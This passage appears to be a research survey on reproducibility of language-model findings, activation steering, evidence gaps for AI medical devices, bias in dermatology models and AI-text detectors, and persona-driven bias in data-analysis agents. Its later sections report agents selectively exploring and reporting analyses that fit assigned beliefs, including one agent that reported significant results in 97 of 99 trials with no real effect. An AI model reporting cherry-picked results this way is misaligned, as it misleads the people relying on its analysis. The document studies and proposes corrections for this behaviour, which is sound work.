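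Researchers who compare models now have to allow for this drift. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested in *HALLMARK* how well models spot invented references in scientific papers. They collected most of their results on 5 May 2026 and others that September, including some for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they had also used in May. They warn that drift between the two dates can change the conclusion when a reader compares May and September results.

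A service can also get worse without any change to the model itself. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced complaints about its programming assistant to three changes: a different default amount of reasoning, an attempt to save computation that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a new standing instruction meant to shorten replies. The problems affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface through which developers use the model directly. Researchers who tested the model only through that interface, as Chen and colleagues had done with GPT-4, would have missed them.

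However, complaints are not always evidence of a decline. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes an independent developer's daily test of Claude Opus 5.5, starting two and a half days after its release. The developer first screened 2,336 questions, and the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. Such questions are of little use for detecting small changes, so the daily test used 78 that the model sometimes got right. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, and these differences are well within the range of chance.

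The test could have missed a drop in accuracy of less than about 6.6 points. In a shorter trial run, accuracy did not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor, Opus 5. Answer length changed more clearly than accuracy when the developer set the model's reasoning effort to low. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, while the model wrote 62% less. Length stayed fairly steady in the daily tests, so a hidden cut in effort is unlikely.

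Sometimes a model becomes unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports an experiment that ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models originally named for it were no longer available, so nobody could run it again as specified. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, recommend that researchers justify their choice of model and state how that choice could undermine their conclusions.

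### How long a finding lasts

Three years after the ChatGPT study, Queen and Zou (2026) asked more broadly, in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, how long published findings about language models stay true as new models replace old ones. They repeated the experiment behind each of 50 widely cited findings on a panel of current models, drawn from 20 that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to estimate how strong each effect was by 30 September 2026, relative to the original result.

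They classed a finding as expired if a fifth of the effect or less remained. Twenty-two findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. One expired finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models rarely invent a reference, though some still do.

Most of the expired findings were capability failures, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document. Those that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. For example, models that grade answers favour their own more strongly than before. Developers have reason to fix well-known failures, so widely cited findings may expire faster than obscure ones. The trend line describes the panel as a whole, so an "expired" effect can still be strong in a particular model.

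Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite this work to argue that findings about AI agents are short-lived. Queen and Zou studied language models in general, but Gunsilius and colleagues add an example involving agents. A 2026 paper that Zou co-wrote had found that agents given the same data tended to reach conclusions that matched the pro- or anti-immigration views they had been told to hold. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent with an assigned view reported a significant result that matched that view.

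The blogger Stephen Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, suggests publishing before peer review, or perhaps skipping review when the results would be stale by the time it ended. His example is an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. He has a point about delay, but the ChatGPT study shows the risk of skipping review. Its first version came out quickly, with a test containing only primes, and the misleading result spread widely before the authors corrected it.

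### Steering a model from inside

Prompts are fragile because the developer controls only the words that go in. If the developer can inspect the model's internal numbers, they can also intervene while it is running. *In-context Vectors* (2023), by Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and Zou, proposed a way to do this using pairs of examples. To make a model less abusive, a developer might pair toxic comments with polite rewrites that have the same meaning.

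A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The method has four steps:

1. Run both texts in each pair through the model and record the activations at the last word, in every layer.
2. Subtract the toxic text's activations from the polite text's.
3. Find the single direction that best captures these differences across all the pairs. This is the in-context vector.
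4. When the model writes, add a multiple of the vector to its activations at every layer and every word, then rescale each activation to its original length.

If h is an activation, v is the part of the vector for that layer and λ is the strength of the steering, the new activation is

h′ = (h + λv) × |h| / |h + λv|

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and two pairs of examples gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The differences have the same first number and opposite second numbers, so the best single direction is (1, 0). An activation of (3, 4) has length 5. Adding this direction with λ = 1 gives (4, 4), and rescaling that to length 5 gives about (3.54, 3.54). The activation has moved in the polite direction without getting longer. A larger λ steers more strongly, but it also moves the model further from its normal activations, and the text may lose its fluency or meaning.

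The usual alternative is to put the examples in the prompt, where they take up space in every request. A developer needs to compute the vector only once, and can then turn it up, turn it off or add it to another vector for a different style. Unlike fine-tuning, the vector doesn't change the model's parameters. In the detoxification experiment, which used small open models, Liu and his co-authors reported that the vector led to less toxic text than either examples in the prompt or fine-tuning.

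Later work gives less reason to prefer steering. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of getting two of Google's open Gemma models to include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then the methods that added a direction to the activations. The comparison left out in-context vectors and tested a different task from removing toxicity, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that developers should try a well-written prompt first. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of a closed service such as ChatGPT don't have, so they can't use it to counter the drift that Chen and colleagues measured.

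## Bias and reliability in medicine and science

Outsiders can rarely test a medical device directly, as they could ChatGPT, so they depend on what its maker discloses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it allows onto the market. For a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu, Kevin Wu, Zou and others read the summaries for all 130 AI devices cleared between January 2015 and December 2020. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) restated the results for policymakers in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*.

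Makers had tested 126 of the 130 devices only on data collected before the device was in use. Such a test can show whether a device reads old scans correctly, but not how doctors use its answers. They might, for instance, rely on it for a first diagnosis when its maker meant it as a second opinion. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which collects the test data while the device is in use. Only 37 summaries reported tests at more than one site, while four reported a single site and 89 gave no number of sites. Fifty-nine omitted the sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 of the device studies mentioned results for groups such as women or Black patients.

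To show why the number of sites matters, the team trained three versions of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They trained one on patients from the National Institutes of Health, one on patients from Stanford and one on patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, then tested each version at all three hospitals. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models were substantially less accurate on patients from other hospitals. Among the Boston patients, the gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the version trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. Wu and colleagues attributed the variation to differences between the hospitals' patients. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and in how they store images,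 and the experiment did not separate these causes.

They recommended that the FDA require makers to test devices at several sites and name those sites in the public summary. They also wanted the agency to encourage prospective studies that compare care with and without the device, and to require monitoring after a device goes on sale. Zou said in an article on Medical Xpress (2021) that he didn't want medical AI to be "overregulated", but that high-risk uses needed to be vetted as thoroughly as drugs.

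Later counts show little improvement. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only 34 of the devices cleared by 5 December 2025 had links to a registered prospective trial. Only the three in the title had studies that measured outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices approved up to August 2024, in which 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

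In his March 2026 interview with EMJ, Zou said that the FDA had cleared over 1,000 AI devices but that only a handful were widely deployed. He blamed uncertainty about how to value an algorithm and who should pay for it. He mentioned insurance data without naming a study, but probably meant a 2023 paper in *NEJM AI* by Kevin Wu, Zou and colleagues. They searched 11 billion US insurance claims for billing codes created for medical AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. This method misses tools that hospitals use without billing for them separately, so actual use may be wider.

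### Two studies of bias

In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou, Zou and colleagues tested three dermatology models on 656 images from Stanford patients with a range of skin tones. The models' published AUCs were often above 0.9, but at Stanford they fell to about 0.6. Zou gave three reasons for the drop in an August 2022 talk, *Responsible Data-Centric AI for Healthcare and Medicine*. About half of it came from mistaken labels in the original tests, because dermatologists had judged those images by eye, while the Stanford diagnoses came from biopsies. The Stanford images also included rarer diseases. And all three models did much worse on dark skin, which was scarce in the images their developers had used, and missed many of the cancers in patients with dark skin.

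Fine-tuning on the new images improved the models, especially on dark skin. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs with help from a model designed to work equally well on light and dark skin. Dermatologists and primary-care doctors both became more accurate, but the primary-care doctors improved more on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin. Leaving the final decision to clinicians, as Zou recommends, can therefore lead to biased diagnoses even when developers have removed the bias from the model.

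In the second study, in 2023, Weixin Liang, Zou and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. On average the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of these essays AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flagged text with predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though the essays now contained AI-written text.

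Those figures are for detectors from early 2023. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs both the TOEFL and the GRE, built detectors for GRE essays that were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. The bias is therefore avoidable, but detectors built for one exam are weak evidence about the products a school might buy.

### Opposed beliefs, same data

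A biopsy can show that a dermatology model was wrong, just as laboratory tests showed which of the Virtual Lab's nanobodies worked. Data analysis often can't be checked this way, because two sound analyses of the same data can disagree. When agents analyse a survey, readers may have only the agents' report to judge the analysis by.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs would change its findings. They wrote two opposed personas for each of four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. One immigration persona wanted much tougher laws and believed that immigration erodes support for welfare, while the other wanted looser laws and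 believed it does not.

Twenty agents took each persona. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

The agents' results on immigration could be compared with people's, because 42 human research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' gap was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human one. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained.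 Agents with opposed personas also reported different results on the other three questions.

No persona told an agent to look for a particular result. Miao and colleagues describe the method as priming by belief alone, but their prompts also began every round by telling the agent to recall its perspective on the question. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) also point out in *ForkSCOPE* that the agents had a preset list of seven kinds of choice to vary, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. The experiment therefore shows what agents do when their instructions push them to search widely with a belief in mind. An ordinary request might produce a smaller gap.

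A different model, GPT-5.4, checked all 160 reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a journal reader would, and not the 99 models that the agent had set aside.

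The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree about as often. The reviews are reasonable evidence that most of the analyses had no glaring fault, but not that the AI reviewer can identify the ones that did.

### Exploration and selection

The logs show that agents with opposed personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened from round to round because the agents explored different kinds of analysis. On immigration, the most important choice was how to measure it. Models based on the number of immigrants living in a country usually gave negative results, while those based on net migration tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used net migration more often than anti-immigration agents did.

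They also interpreted the same evidence differently. An anti-immigration agent saw a small negative estimate and took it as a sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same estimate, attributed it to other differences between countries, and decided to compare each country with itself over time.

The model an agent selected to report at the end was closer to the agent's assigned belief than the average model from its tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions. A person can also explore and select this way, deliberately or not, but an agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

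### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

The usual measure of statistical evidence does not detect this. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect and someone repeated the same analysis on new data. It takes the choice of analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

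m(t₀) = 2 × min{ P[T(A) ≤ t₀], P[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from the sound ones, and T(A) is its result on the actual data. The formula doubles the smaller tail, as a two-sided p-value does. If the reported result is 3 and 20 of 1,000 sound analyses give 3 or more, the m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

A small p-value supports a finding, but a small m-value is a reason for caution, because it means that most sound analyses would have given a less striking result. It doesn't prove the finding wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the best one if the others share a weakness.

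To calculate an m-value, one needs a large collection of sound analyses, and researchers rarely record the ones they discard. Agentic Bootstrap has agents produce them:

1. Give a language model the dataset and the question, and have it write personas with opposed beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Run several independent agents for each persona, and save every analysis they try. For immigration, 60 agents produced about 6,000.
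3. Have AI reviewers check each analysis, repair it where possible and discard those with serious errors. This left 4,392.
4. Find where the reported result falls among the results that remain, and calculate its m-value.

For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared Z-scores, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. Researchers usually call a result significant when its Z-score is below about −2 or above about 2. The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so sound analyses could support a strong negative effect, a positive one or none. The collection cost about $100 and can be reused for any number of claims about the same question and data.

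Miao and colleagues then used it to judge 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents had never tried, so part of the excess may exist only because the agents' collection was incomplete.

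The authors acknowledge that an m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts that produced the collection, and another run may give a different number. They want researchers to fix and report these choices, though drift in model behaviour will still limit exact repetition. As a check, they rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values ranked the human analyses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, and agreed for 93% of them on whether m was below 0.05. This is reassuring about the general pattern, but less so about any single analysis. If about 13.5% of the analyses fell below 0.05 in each set, roughly a quarter of those below it in one set were not below it in the other.

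### Replaying the agent

The main objection of Gunsilius and colleagues is that whoever chooses the personas can change the m-value. This check does not address that objection, because the second model used the same kinds of persona. If someone adds an extremely anti-immigration persona, its agents will probably contribute more strongly negative results. A negative finding that once looked extreme may then look ordinary, although neither the finding nor the data has changed. Gunsilius and colleagues add that an m-value measures how unusual a result is, not how strong the evidence for it is. The group's tests also suggested that personas may be losing their effect in newer models.

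While repeating the experiment, they found that the data file Miao and colleagues released matched some respondents to the wrong countries. The gap between personas was just as clear in their corrected file, so the error does not explain the original result.

Their alternative keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data. It relies on the fact that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again:

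1. Let the agent finish its analysis of the full dataset and report a p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. Separate the subsamples on which the p-value is p or lower from the rest.
3. Reset the agent and give it subsamples of both kinds with the original prompt. Record how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. If it does so more often when the result looks favourable, raise the p-value accordingly.

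If a is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and b is the share of the others, then

corrected p = (p × a) / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

When a and b are equal, the p-value doesn't change.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on the immigration data. They told GPT-6-Luna that it was working for a pro-immigration think tank, which wanted to lead with its "most compelling finding". The agent reported that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It chose this analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but on only 32 of 500 others. So a is 0.158, b is 0.064, and the corrected p-value is about 0.030. The finding is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported.

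The same finding had an m-value of 0.23, which is not a warning sign. The agent had compared six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate, but many of the other analyses gave equally negative results, so the finding was typical.

The correction also worked in simulations. When asked for a compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant one in 97 of 99 artificial trials of a job programme that had no effect. After correction, five remained significant, about the 5% expected by chance. However, the correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

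Replay suits a researcher who has used an agent and wants a valid p-value, but it takes hundreds of extra runs for each finding. It can't be applied to a published human analysis, because the people who did it can't redo the work as if for the first time. The m-value can be used for such an analysis, provided that its users declare their personas and don't treat the result as a measure of evidence.

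Replay also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the results. A researcher who dislikes an agent's first answer can ask it to try again, and resetting the agent does not reproduce the decision to ask again. Miao and colleagues leave joint analyses by people and agents to future work.
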